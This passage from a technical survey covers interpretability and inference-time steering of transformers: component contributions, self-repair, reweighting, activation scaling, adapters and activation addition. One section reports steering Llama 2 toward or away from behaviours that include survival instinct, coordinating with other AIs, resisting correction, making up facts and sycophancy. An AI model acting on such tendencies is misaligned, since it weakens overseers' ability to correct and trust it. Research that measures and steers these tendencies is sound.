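Hewitt adds that even a network without skip paths is a "sum" of its layers' outputs, if one gives the last layer a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. That is true, but an early layer in such a network has no direct contribution to measure, while in a transformer each layer's output also reaches the output layer by a route that no later layer alters. The objection therefore doesn't affect the exact division of a completed run into direct contributions, but it does rule out using that division to predict what happens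 when one changes a term. Hewitt doesn't claim that steering or the logit lens fails in practice, only that each method needs its own experimental support.

### Ranking components

One can rank heads and MLPs by how much each directly adds to the logit of the correct token, or to that token's lead over a rival token. *Exploring the Residual Stream of Transformers for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yu, 2023) uses a variant, the increase in the token's log-probability when one adds a component's output to the stream at that point.

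Measuring contributions by the change in a token's probability would understate those of early layers. If an output raises the token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.027 or from 0.50 to 0.73, depending on where it starts. The second increase is 14 times as large as the first. The log-probability rises by 0.98 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, so using it favours outputs added while the token is still unlikely, but this bias is much smaller. The token's logit lead over other tokens rises by 1 in both cases.

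Yu applied the method to a 16-layer model that completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and compared "Paris" with "London", another capital, and "Bordeaux", another French city. Attention in the last four layers gave "Paris" its lead over "London", and the useful vectors all came from the position of the word "France". Most of the late separation between "Paris" and "Bordeaux" came from the MLPs in layers 11 to 13. Most of the helpful neurons in these MLPs wrote vectors that favoured city names. These neurons were activated mainly by information that earlier attention sublayers had brought from the word "capital", so that word affected the answer indirectly.

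Across a thousand other sentences, the ten most helpful neurons of an MLP accounted for at most 35 per cent of its total contribution. Reweighting a few neurons to change a fact would leave many others contributing to the same token, and would also affect other tokens.

### When later layers compensate

Deleting a head that contributes 3 nats to the correct answer often lowers that answer's score by less than 3 nats. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer increased its contribution and replaced part of what was lost. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token. When an earlier layer no longer supports that token, the MLPs lower its score less, which further reduces the damage.

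The best-understood case of compensation for a deleted component is in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads called name movers copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. Two later heads normally reduce the score of a name that earlier layers already predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that these heads suppress the name less when the name movers are deleted, and that this accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation. In a simplified case, a name mover adds 3 nats to the score and a suppressing head subtracts 1 in response. Deleting the name mover removes both effects, so the score falls by 2 nats rather than 3.

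*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with that head's output on a different text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct contribution. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, replacing many of the heads in the later layers lowered the logit by less than the head had contributed. This partial compensation is called **self-repair**. Normalization can cause some of it without any layer adapting, because it scales up the remaining contributions when the residual stream's norm shrinks.

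A large direct contribution doesn't guarantee a large causal effect. The contributions are recorded in a run where every component has a weight of 1, so they are of limited use for controlling a model by changing those weights. A gradient computed on the same run would include the responses of normalization and later layers, but only for very small changes in the weight. One has to apply a weight of 2 to learn what it does, whether it does the same on other prompts, and whether it leaves the rest of the text intact.

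### Four streams in a DeepSeek model

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) both measured and intervened on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model with 284 billion parameters and four residual streams. Its mHC design limits how much the streams can amplify one another. They ran the model on text from the web corpus C4 and recorded how it divided its reading and writing among the streams at every branch.

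If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the four streams, the effective number of streams is

n = 1/(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²)

This measure of how evenly the weight is spread across the four streams is 4 when their shares are equal and 1 when a single stream has all the weight. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Values near 2 can also occur when all four streams have some weight. For example, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The favoured streams changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 received the most reading weight at 32 of the 44 branches in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 did at 36 of the 42 branches in the later layers.

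Mixing between the streams was strongest in the early layers. The reported averages imply that each stream took about 9 per cent of its next value from the other three at each branch in layers 0 to 21, and about 2 per cent in layers 22 to 42. The streams stayed distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between them after the first layer.

Zhao and colleagues then simplified the trained model without retraining it. When they removed the smallest reading or writing weights, they scaled up the rest to keep the same total. Scores are percentages averaged over six benchmarks.

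| Change | Perplexity on C4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | 84.22 |
| Three largest reading weights only | 11.42 | 83.84 |
| Three largest writing weights only | 11.46 | 84.17 |
| Two largest reading weights only | 12.51 | 81.30 |
| Two largest writing weights only | 12.72 | 77.63 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 84.26 |
| No mixing in any layer | 15.88 | 80.94 |
| Mixing in layers 0–21 fixed at its average | 11.18 | 83.98 |

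Removing the weakest path for each token reduced performance by at most 0.38 points. Removing the third path reduced it by 2.92 points for reading and 6.59 for writing, even though the effective number of paths was about two. Most of the loss for writing came from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where the score fell from 95.8 to 58.2. Perplexity barely reflected this drop, rising only slightly more than in the reading test.

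Smaller models can behave differently. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that in models of 120 and 360 million parameters, one stream carried most of the signal throughout. Starting the streams with different values reduced this and improved performance. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters, deleted two streams at a time and then restored one. After they deleted streams 0 and 1, restoring stream 0 undid 84 per cent of the change in the output probabilities, while restoring stream 1 undid 59 per cent. They found such imbalances even between streams whose contents were similar by a standard measure. However, the model was weak, since it passed a knowledge check on 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

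The DeepSeek measurements also allow more specific predictions about steering an mHC model. The late layers mix the streams so little that a vector added to one stream at layer 22 would still have roughly half its strength in that stream at the end, assuming the rest spreads evenly over the other three. Late branches read mostly from streams 2 and 3, so adding the vector to either of those should have more effect than adding it to stream 0 or 1. Fixing the early mixing at its average hardly changed the model, so one set of measured matrices should be enough to predict how a vector spreads on most texts.

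## Experiments that rescale a model's own components at inference

A recorded run gives only a rough idea of how weighting a component will change the output, so several groups have applied weights and measured the result. Some reweight the contributions stored from a finished run. Others multiply activations while the model is running, so every later layer computes on the changed values.

### Reweighting stored contributions

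The component reweighting of Chang and colleagues is a way to classify text with very few labelled examples. Given 24 of them, it puts three or four in the prompt and runs the model once on each of the others. At the last token it stores gⱼ(t), the direct contribution of every head and MLP j to the logit of each label t. It then looks for weights wⱼ that minimize

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ Σ |wⱼ|

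where the first sum runs over the training examples and P is the softmax of Σ wⱼ gⱼ(t) over the labels. The model itself plays no part in this step, which takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

Llama-2-7B has 1,056 attention heads and MLPs in total, so the method fits 1,056 weights to about 20 examples. Without the second term, an L1 penalty, almost any set of labels would be easy to fit. All weights start at 1, but the penalty pulls them towards 0, so a component that doesn't help on the training examples tends to drop out of the sum.

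Chang and colleagues tested four models on eight tasks, including judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. "Calibration" is a much simpler method that learns one weight per label from the same examples and applies it to the model's output probabilities.

| Model | 3 or 4 examples in the prompt | 24 examples in the prompt | Calibration | Component reweighting |
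|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 73.5 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0 | 72.7 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Reweighting beats a prompt with all 24 examples by 6.0, 2.2, 5.1 and 1.6 points on the four models. Mistral's 5.1-point gain partly reflects a weak baseline, since the longer prompt made that model worse. Calibration, which weights only the two to four labels and doesn't use the model's internals, achieves about two thirds of the total gain. Weighting a thousand components improves on calibration by 0.5 to 2.1 points. This difference is statistically significant for every model but small, and it is smallest for the newest one.

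Calibration probably comes so close because much of the error in these tasks is a bias towards one label, and many components have such a bias. Between 23 and 30 per cent of components, depending on the model, gave the same label for all 2,000 test examples. The most biased ones didn't change even when every example in the prompt had the opposite label. Such a component adds a nearly constant bias to the sum, which can be removed by lowering the component's weight or by correcting the total at the end.

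### Single components that beat the whole model

Other components are surprisingly accurate on their own. If one ignores the rest of the sum and picks the label with the largest gⱼ(t), the best component of Llama-2-7B averages 66.6 per cent accuracy over the eight tasks, against 61.2 for the full model with the same prompts. On film reviews, the figures are 91.7 and 75.8 respectively. In the other three models, the best component beats the full model by an average of 4.5, 1.7 and 0.7 percentage points.

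Chang and colleagues chose the best component on the test set, which inflates these figures because the highest of a thousand scores is partly luck. A fairer test applied the component that did best on film reviews to Yelp reviews, without choosing again. In Llama-2-7B, the component scored 94.9 per cent and the full model 84.7. In Llama-2-13B the two were level, and in Mistral and Llama-3 the full model was better by one or two points. So for reviews, the effect is real in the weakest model but disappears in the stronger ones. On medical sentence pairs, single components kept a clear lead in three of the four models.

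The worst components do much worse than guessing. In Llama-2-7B, one component, again the extreme case on the test set, is right on only 12.1 per cent of film reviews. With only two labels, reversing the sign of its contribution would make it right on 87.9 per cent, so a reliably wrong component can be as useful as a reliably right one. Three of the five worst heads on this task attended strongly to the label words in the prompt, usually more to the correct one, and then lowered its logit. They resemble the copy-suppressing heads of GPT-2 Small. On other tasks, the worst heads mostly attended to punctuation or line breaks, and their function there is unknown.

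A set of weights is useful only if components behave consistently. The accuracies of Llama-2-7B's components had an average correlation of 0.80 across different example sentences in the same prompt format, 0.57 between formats that differed by as little as a space or a line break, and 0.34 between unrelated formats. Weights learned for one prompt format therefore shouldn't be expected to suit another. The method also covers only classification with one-word labels. Generating text would require splitting and reweighting the logits again at every token.

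### Medical jargon

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) used component reweighting to examine how medical fine-tuning had changed a model. It compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. The medical model was worse both at choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options and at deciding whether a word in a patient's record was jargon.

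| Model | Definitions, before | Definitions, after | Identification, before | Identification, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 76.1 | 76.9 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| UltraMedical | 74.1 | 74.2 | 53.1 | 56.1 |

Guessing gives 20 per cent on the first task and 50 per cent on the second, so neither model is good at identifying jargon. UltraMedical's main error was labelling ordinary words such as "tablet" as jargon. Reweighting set the weights of one MLP and one head in the last layers to almost zero, which corrected many of these errors but created new ones in which the model labelled jargon as ordinary words. On identification, this narrowed the gap to the unmodified Instruct model from 5.7 points to 2.7, although the paper's abstract claims that it closes the gap between the models. In the two corrected cases that Keng and Sun print, the "jargon" label's lead falls from about 2 nats to 0.0,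 so the two labels are almost tied.

The two suppressed components were also among the best at picking definitions. The weights that suppress them would probably damage that task, so a user would need a separate set for each task. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) suggests keeping a library of fitted weights and choosing among them at inference, since each set is tiny compared with the model.

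For Instruct, the same procedure lowered accuracy on identification. Keng and Sun attribute this to the model's errors being roughly balanced between the two labels, which left no bias to remove. This fits the calibration results above, since reweighting seems to help most when a model leans too far towards one answer.

### Scaling activations in a running model

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, multiply activations during the run itself. At each chosen place in the model, the vector h becomes

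h(1 + βα)

The number α is learned and varies by location in the model. A single number β sets the strength and direction of the whole intervention. The model is unchanged at β = 0, and reversing the sign of β swaps increases and decreases. When the intervention is applied to a branch's output, the component weight is 1 + βα, which can also differ between tokens. For example, α = 0.5 gives a weight of 1.5 at β = 1 and 0.5 at β = −1.

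Training pursues three aims at once:

- **Effectiveness.** At β = 1 the logit of the correct answer should exceed that of one particular wrong answer, and at β = −1 the order should reverse.
- **Faithfulness.** The probabilities of unrelated tokens should stay the same.
- **Minimality.** Most of the α should be close to 0. This is again an L1 penalty, but a component that doesn't matter now keeps its normal weight of 1. In component reweighting it would be pushed towards 0.

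The formula for faithfulness doesn't quite match its definition, because it measures the divergence between the whole output distribution before and after the change, including the two answers. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Berlin" 0.1, and the intervention only swaps these probabilities, the result is exactly as intended, but the formula still counts 1.46 nats against faithfulness. The first two aims therefore conflict more than they need to.

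Both tasks were synthetic. In one, the prompt makes a false statement that contradicts what the model learned in training ("The capital of Germany is Paris") and then asks for the capital. In the other, the model completes sentences such as "When Anne met with Tom, Tom gave the book to". Stoehr and colleagues compared scaling to steering vectors learned at the same places for the same three aims.

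Scaling needs far fewer numbers than vectors do. For a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL, one multiplier per layer and token requires 912 numbers (48 × 19), whereas one 1,600-entry vector per layer and token requires 1,459,200. Stoehr and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT2-Small with many different settings. For each pair of aims, they kept the results that no other result beat on both. Each method produced about half of these results for effectiveness and faithfulness, but scaling produced about 85 per cent for effectiveness and minimality.

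The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because minimality counts individual numbers. A steering vector at a single place in GPT2-Small has 768 of them, which puts steering at a large disadvantage before training begins. The result might have been closer if the measure had counted places instead.

Scaling also looks weaker when the interventions are tested directly on new prompts. The scores below are for GPT2-Small on the capitals task, with the same settings for all methods. A score of 0 is perfect, and −1 means that the total shortfall from the required logit order, summed over β = 1 and β = −1, averaged 1 nat.

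| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Steering vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Text-dependent scaling | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

With these settings, scaling often failed to reverse the answer even on the training prompts. All three methods did badly when the wording changed, even though every prompt had the same length.

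The last row is an extension for prompts of varying length. The first two methods tie each parameter to a position, such as the fifth token, which is useless if the relevant word turns up elsewhere. The extension computes the multiplier from the activation itself:

α = g · h/‖h‖

The vector g is learned once for each layer and branch type and is used at all positions. It acts as a detector, so the output grows where h points in a direction similar to g and shrinks where h points the opposite way. In one example, the method found the correct name even though it was in a different place. But g has as many entries as h, so this version loses part of the parameter savings. The largest models in the study have about 1.5 billion parameters, and the study includes no tests on longer or more natural text.

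### When later layers respond

Take the simplified case from the previous section, in which one head adds 3 nats to the correct name and a later head subtracts 1 in response. Suppose that the later head's response is proportional to what it reads, and ignore normalization. The combined effect of the two heads is then:

| Weight on the first head | Stored contributions | Running model |
|---|---|---|
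| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |

The stored −1 dates from a run in which the first head was present, so it remains even after that head has gone.

Chang and colleagues deleted components from a running Llama-2-7B to test whether a component's direct contribution predicts the effect of removing it. Removing the 50 components with the best direct contributions, about 5 per cent of the total, cut accuracy from 70.0 to 26.8 per cent on news topics and from 75.8 to 53.4 on film reviews. Removing the 50 worst raised accuracy by 2.6 points on news topics and 1.3 on one sentence-pair task, but lowered it by 3.5 on the other two tasks. Direct contribution therefore predicted fairly well which components the running model needed, but poorly which it could do without. Some of the components with harmful direct contributions presumably produce output that later layers use.

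Keng and Sun found a similar limit on their identification task, where deleting the best components hurt performance about as much as deleting random ones. On the definitions task, deleting the best 20 components reduced both models to chance accuracy.

Stoehr and colleagues converted scores into weights more directly, by inserting scores from existing component-ranking methods as α in their own formula. On a prompt about capitals, scores obtained by replacing activations and rerunning GPT2-Small reversed the answer, as did a gradient-based approximation of those scores, but direct contributions did not. The direct contributions were on a much larger scale than the other scores, which may explain part of the failure, but it would be unwise to use them as weights for a running model.

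### Smaller parts than a head or an MLP

The same multiplication can be applied to individual neurons. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron, and *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) multiplies the activations of selected neurons by a factor α just before the MLP's second matrix. A variant finds the main directions in which these activations vary and adds α times the current activation's component along them. The paper calls this additive steering, but it is closer to a component weight because it amplifies a component the activation already has and adds nothing when the activations are at their average.

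*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) scales only the part of a head's output that depends on certain attention links. It isolates that part by running the head once normally and once with those links blocked, and taking the difference between the two outputs. It then multiplies the difference by factors from 0 to 3. As a control, it checks that answers to culturally neutral questions stay the same, which matters because most heads have more than one function.

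### Damping heads to change a model's manner

The successes so far all involve choosing between a few known words. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) attempted the harder task of changing a general trait of the model's answers, such as how readily it admits uncertainty. Sadasivan found the heads most associated with the trait and multiplied their outputs by a factor below 1. Another language model then judged the answers for both the trait and accuracy. Most of the tests used questions about cooking.

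| Model | Trait | Change in the trait | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Appropriate hedging | None | 7 points worse |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Checking its own answer | Wrong direction | None |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Appropriate hedging | No steady trend | Fell, then recovered |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, repeated | Appropriate hedging | Wrong direction | Worse |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, other way of choosing heads | Appropriate hedging | No usable direction found | Not measured |

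None of the five experiments succeeded. The third looked promising, but the improvement vanished when the fourth repeated it with a different random seed. The fifth seems to have ended before any damping. The heads it selected appeared to separate good answers from bad ones strongly, yet their average outputs for the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96 or more. The apparent separation came from a direction in which the outputs hardly varied.

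The experiment is too narrow to support Sadasivan's conclusion that at this scale heads carry style rather than disposition. It selected heads by how their outputs differed between two groups of answers at the final token, which is a correlation, and it only reduced their weights instead of learning them from the desired outcome, as the two methods above do. It also covered only two small models and essentially one subject. The result suggests that choosing heads by correlation and turning them down is not a dependable way to change how a model behaves. It is also a good reason to repeat any such experiment with a second seed.

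### Weakening the skip path

All these methods scale what a branch writes. One could instead scale what the stream already holds:

x ← αx + F(Norm(x))

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, give a reason to try rescaling. The residual stream at each position starts as the embedding of the current token but has to end as a prediction of the next one, so the current token's embedding may interfere with the prediction. Using the logit lens on Gemma-2-2B, they found that the stream resembled the current token in the early layers and the next token only from about layer 17 of 26.

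Lys and colleagues tested a weaker skip path during training. They trained 12-layer models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, weakening the path at one layer at a time. Weakening it at the first layer gave the clearest improvement. Removing the path altogether (α = 0) made training worse, as one would expect since it carries gradients. In another version, the model learned where to weaken the path and soon settled on the last layer. The learned version scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the ordinary model on four text collections, while weakening at a fixed layer raised scores by 0.1 to 0.4. They report no error bars, and differences this small could come from the random seed.

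These results only partly support the idea that the current token gets in the way. If the current token were the problem, weakening the path should work best around the middle layers or later, where the model shifts from representing that token to predicting the next one. The result at the last layer fits this, but the result at the first layer does not.

A trained model is a different matter, and here the experiments of Stoehr and colleagues turn out to be relevant. In their GPT2-XL example they scaled the residual stream itself after each layer. If the multiplier c is positive, the next branch normalizes it away and reads the same vector as before, so the stream becomes

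cx + F(Norm(x))

This applies the formula of Lys and colleagues at inference, to one token at a time. The learned multipliers strengthened the stream at the name intended as the output and weakened it at the other name. Like DeepNorm's scaled skip path, this changes the relative weight of what later branches add. A multiplier of c = 2 halves that weight at the scaled token, and c = 0.5 doubles it.

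Weakening the skip path can therefore help steer a trained model when the location and amount of weakening are learned. Weakening it uniformly may not improve the model, because the weights of every later layer are adapted to a residual stream that carries its earlier contents forward at full strength.

### Image generators

Component weights also work outside language. Many recent image generators are diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. They have a residual stream for each patch of the image, and built-in multipliers set the strength of each attention and feed-forward branch. As *Quality-Aware Modulation for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes, the model computes these multipliers from the prompt and the current step.

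*Calibri* (2026) applies another multiplier to the output of one block at a time, setting it to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 or 1.5, and scores the resulting images. Deleting a block (a factor of 0) sometimes improved the images, and for every block at least one of the six factors scored better than the original. Picking the best of six would sometimes produce an apparent improvement by chance, but is unlikely to do so for every block unless the differences are tiny. Training evidently doesn't leave each block at the strength that scores best, perhaps because the training objective is to predict noise rather than to maximize such a score.

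### Branches with a dial for the user

People who use image generators set weights of this kind routinely, mostly on parts that somebody added after training. The most common is the **low-rank adapter** (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for language models. It leaves a trained matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + s · BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, while W has 16.8 million. Training determines B and A, and the user chooses s. An s of 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the adapted model, and values in between give a weaker version of the new style or skill.

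The dial is not linear, however. If a branch has adapters on two successive matrices, its output contains the product

(W₂ + sΔ₂)(W₁ + sΔ₁) = W₂W₁ + s(Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁) + s²Δ₂Δ₁

Scaling an adapter by s = 0.5 halves the middle terms and reduces the last one to a quarter of its size. At s = 2, the middle terms double and the last one quadruples, so turning an adapter up disproportionately amplifies effects that depend on both changes together. If an adapter modifies the matrices that compute attention scores, its effect also passes through a softmax. In a language model or diffusion transformer, all of these effects reach the residual stream.

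**ControlNet**, which Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala published in 2023, lets a user specify the layout of an image with a sketch, a depth map or a human pose. It trains a copy of half the generator to process this extra input, and adds the copy's outputs to the original network. The connecting layers start at zero so that, as in ReZero, the addition changes nothing at first. A "conditioning scale" multiplies the copy's outputs before they are added. At 0 the extra input has no effect, and at 1 it has the same effect as in training.

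The original ControlNet was built for Stable Diffusion, whose main network is a U-Net rather than a transformer. A U-Net shrinks the image through a series of convolutional layers and then enlarges it again. Long skip connections carry details from the shrinking half directly to the layer of the same size in the enlarging half. The network has no single running sum that every layer adds to, although individual blocks have residual connections and some contain small transformers. ControlNet adds its outputs to the long skip connections and the middle of the network. Later versions for diffusion transformers add their outputs to a residual stream.

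**FreeU** (Chenyang Si and colleagues, 2023) needs no training. At each stage of its enlarging half, the U-Net concatenates features from the previous layer, called the backbone, with features from the long skip connection. FreeU multiplies part of the backbone features by a number somewhat above 1 and reduces the slowly varying part of the skip features. Si and colleagues had found that the backbone does most of the noise removal, that the skip connections mainly supply fine detail, and that amplifying the backbone alone made images too smooth.

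FreeU and the original ControlNet are only loosely related to weighting a residual stream. In a U-Net, a "skip" is a long connection between the two halves of the network, and the stages that FreeU modifies concatenate the skip features with the backbone features instead of adding them. Scaling down that connection reduces one source of detail, whereas scaling down a transformer's skip path weakens everything accumulated in the residual stream so far.

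## Experiments that add a weighted direction to the stream

Component weights scale what the model computes anyway, whereas activation steering adds a vector v from outside to the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token:

h ← h + α · v

As before, α is the steering strength.

### Building a vector for cheerfulness

Suppose one wants a model to write more cheerfully. One writes pairs of prompts that differ only in mood, such as a cheerful and a gloomy request to describe the same morning. The model runs on all of them, and a program records the residual stream at one layer, say at the last token of each prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

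v = mean(h on cheerful prompts) − mean(h on gloomy prompts)

With a residual stream of two numbers, the recordings might look like this:

| Subject | Cheerful | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|
| The morning | (5, 2) | (1, 2) |
| The weather | (3, 6) | (−1, 6) |
| Work | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |

This gives v = (4, 0). The second number depends only on the subject, so it cancels. If all the cheerful prompts were about holidays and all the gloomy ones about tax returns, it would not cancel. The vector would then point partly towards holidays, and steering with it would bring holidays into the text.

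Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters when a steering vector picks up the topic of its examples, in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They built vectors for ten concepts, first from balanced examples and then from examples of which about 90 per cent shared a topic. The skewed vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction of that topic, and the steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. Their remedy keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which the wanted concept varies more than other concepts do. This lowered the similarity to 0.07 and raised the score for vectors built from the skewed examples to 0.54.

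The experimenter must also choose the layer at which to add the direction. Early layers may not have computed anything that corresponds to the mood of a text, and near the last layers few branches remain to act on the change. Most experimenters try many layers and keep the one with the largest effect, which is usually near the middle.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the token position where one records the stream and the position where one adds the vector v. These positions can differ. For example, one can record at the end of a prompt and then add v at every token of the answer.

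Researchers choose α by starting with a small value and raising it until the text becomes cheerful, stopping before the quality suffers. A negative α should make the text gloomier. Because any large enough disturbance changes a model's output, a careful experiment also tries random vectors of the same length for comparison, as *What Does Activation Steering Control?* does.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

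Steering with a single vector makes sense only if a concept such as cheerfulness corresponds to roughly the same direction in every text, and if moving further along that direction means more cheerfulness. These assumptions are a form of the **linear representation hypothesis**, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

Part of the evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from the stream. A successful probe shows that the stream contains the information, but later layers might ignore it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) argue that steering is stronger evidence because adding a direction to the stream changes what the model writes.

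This shows that adding the direction affects the output on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the direction represents only cheerfulness, or that no other direction would have the same effect. The effect also may not grow in proportion to α, because every later branch responds nonlinearly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives laws for how the output depends on α. In the paper's model, most token probabilities rise and then fall as α increases.

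### Activation addition

Turner and colleagues used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and called their method **activation addition**. They padded the shorter prompt with spaces, ran the model on both and subtracted one stream from the other at each token. This gave one vector per token, which they multiplied by α and added to the stream at the first few tokens of the user's prompt. They added nothing at the tokens the model generated afterwards, so the vectors affected those tokens only through attention.

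The main example in "Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering" made GPT-2 XL write about weddings. The researchers subtracted the stream on a blank prompt from the stream on "weddings" and added the difference to the stream on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". At the sixth layer, where this worked best, over 90 per cent of the continuations turned to weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. Using the same method with other single words raised the share of text on the chosen topic by 5 to 20 per cent, except for "art".

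They also measured perplexity on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings. With the vector, perplexity fell to 0.875 times its usual value on the wedding sentences and was 0.994 times its usual value on the unrelated ones. Typing the word "weddings" in front of each sentence gave ratios of 0.890 and 1.132, respectively. So the vector helped the model predict wedding text about as much as the word did, without hurting its predictions on unrelated text.

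In the sentiment test, the models had to continue a film review with the opposite opinion. Steering raised the success rate for negative to positive continuations from 44.5 to 56.4 per cent in OPT, an open model from Meta, and from 41.7 to 66.9 per cent in Llama 3 8B. For positive to negative continuations, the rate rose from 17.5 to 43.2 per cent in OPT and from 13.8 to 26.8 per cent in Llama 3. Steering had a smaller effect on toxic language. An automatic toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3. The steered text was less fluent in all these tests.

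Some vectors failed to produce the intended effect. Adding the vector for "Love" minus "Hate" turned a hateful opening into an affectionate one, but the vector for "Love" minus a blank prompt did not. An attempt to make the model shout after every mention of a goose produced only garbled text. Each sample text in the paper is the most striking of three attempts, so the counts and perplexities are better evidence.

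Turner and colleagues tested whether activation addition merely has the same effect as adding an extra word to the prompt. They took the difference between the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. The text became hardly any angrier, whereas the difference recorded at layer 20 worked well. They conclude that the effect comes mostly from the processing in the layers before layer 20. They partly acknowledge a weakness in the test. Residual stream vectors have a much smaller norm in the first layers, so the embedding difference was probably also much smaller relative to the stream at layer 20.

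### Contrastive activation addition

When v comes from one pair of prompts, it includes many accidental differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, "A" or "B", one of which matches the behaviour of interest. They recorded the stream at the answer letter. The choice of letter also affects the recorded stream, but this effect cancels in the average if "A" is the matching answer in half of the pairs. At inference they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

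"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. To choose a layer, it added and subtracted each behaviour's vector at every layer in turn. The effect was largest at about layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. In the smaller model, examples of opposite behaviour first separated into visible groups shortly before that layer. For refusal, this happened abruptly at layer 10.

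The table shows two of their tests, both with steering at layer 13. The left half gives the average probability, in per cent, that the larger model assigned to the matching answer on 50 new multiple-choice questions. The right half gives GPT-4's rating, on a scale up to 10, of how strongly the smaller model's written answers showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Choice, α = −1 | 0 | 1 | Written, α = −1 | 0 | 1 |
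|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 20 | 22 | 39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 45 | 57 | 83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Making up facts | 42 | 54 | 78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 44 | 49 | 66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 28 | 35 | 63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Agreeing with the user | 56 | 63 | 60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
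| Refusing requests | 56 | 78 | 86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Panickssery and colleagues say that the method steers the multiple-choice results consistently for all seven behaviours, but in the larger model, adding the vector for agreement slightly lowered the probability of the agreeing answer. Written answers are a more demanding test, because the vectors come from single letters in a multiple-choice format. Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours in the written answers, but refusal didn't change in either direction.

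Panickssery and colleagues found that the vector from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones. They infer that it captures a general representation of the behaviour rather than something specific to one layer. However, the stream is usually shorter in earlier layers, so the same vector is larger relative to the stream there, which could explain some of the stronger effect. The effect dropped sharply from about layer 17, and the researchers suggest that the model may already have used the information by then.

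### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that generates contrasting pairs from the name of a character trait and a short description, which saves writing hundreds of pairs by hand for each behaviour. The experiments focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts, but also covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

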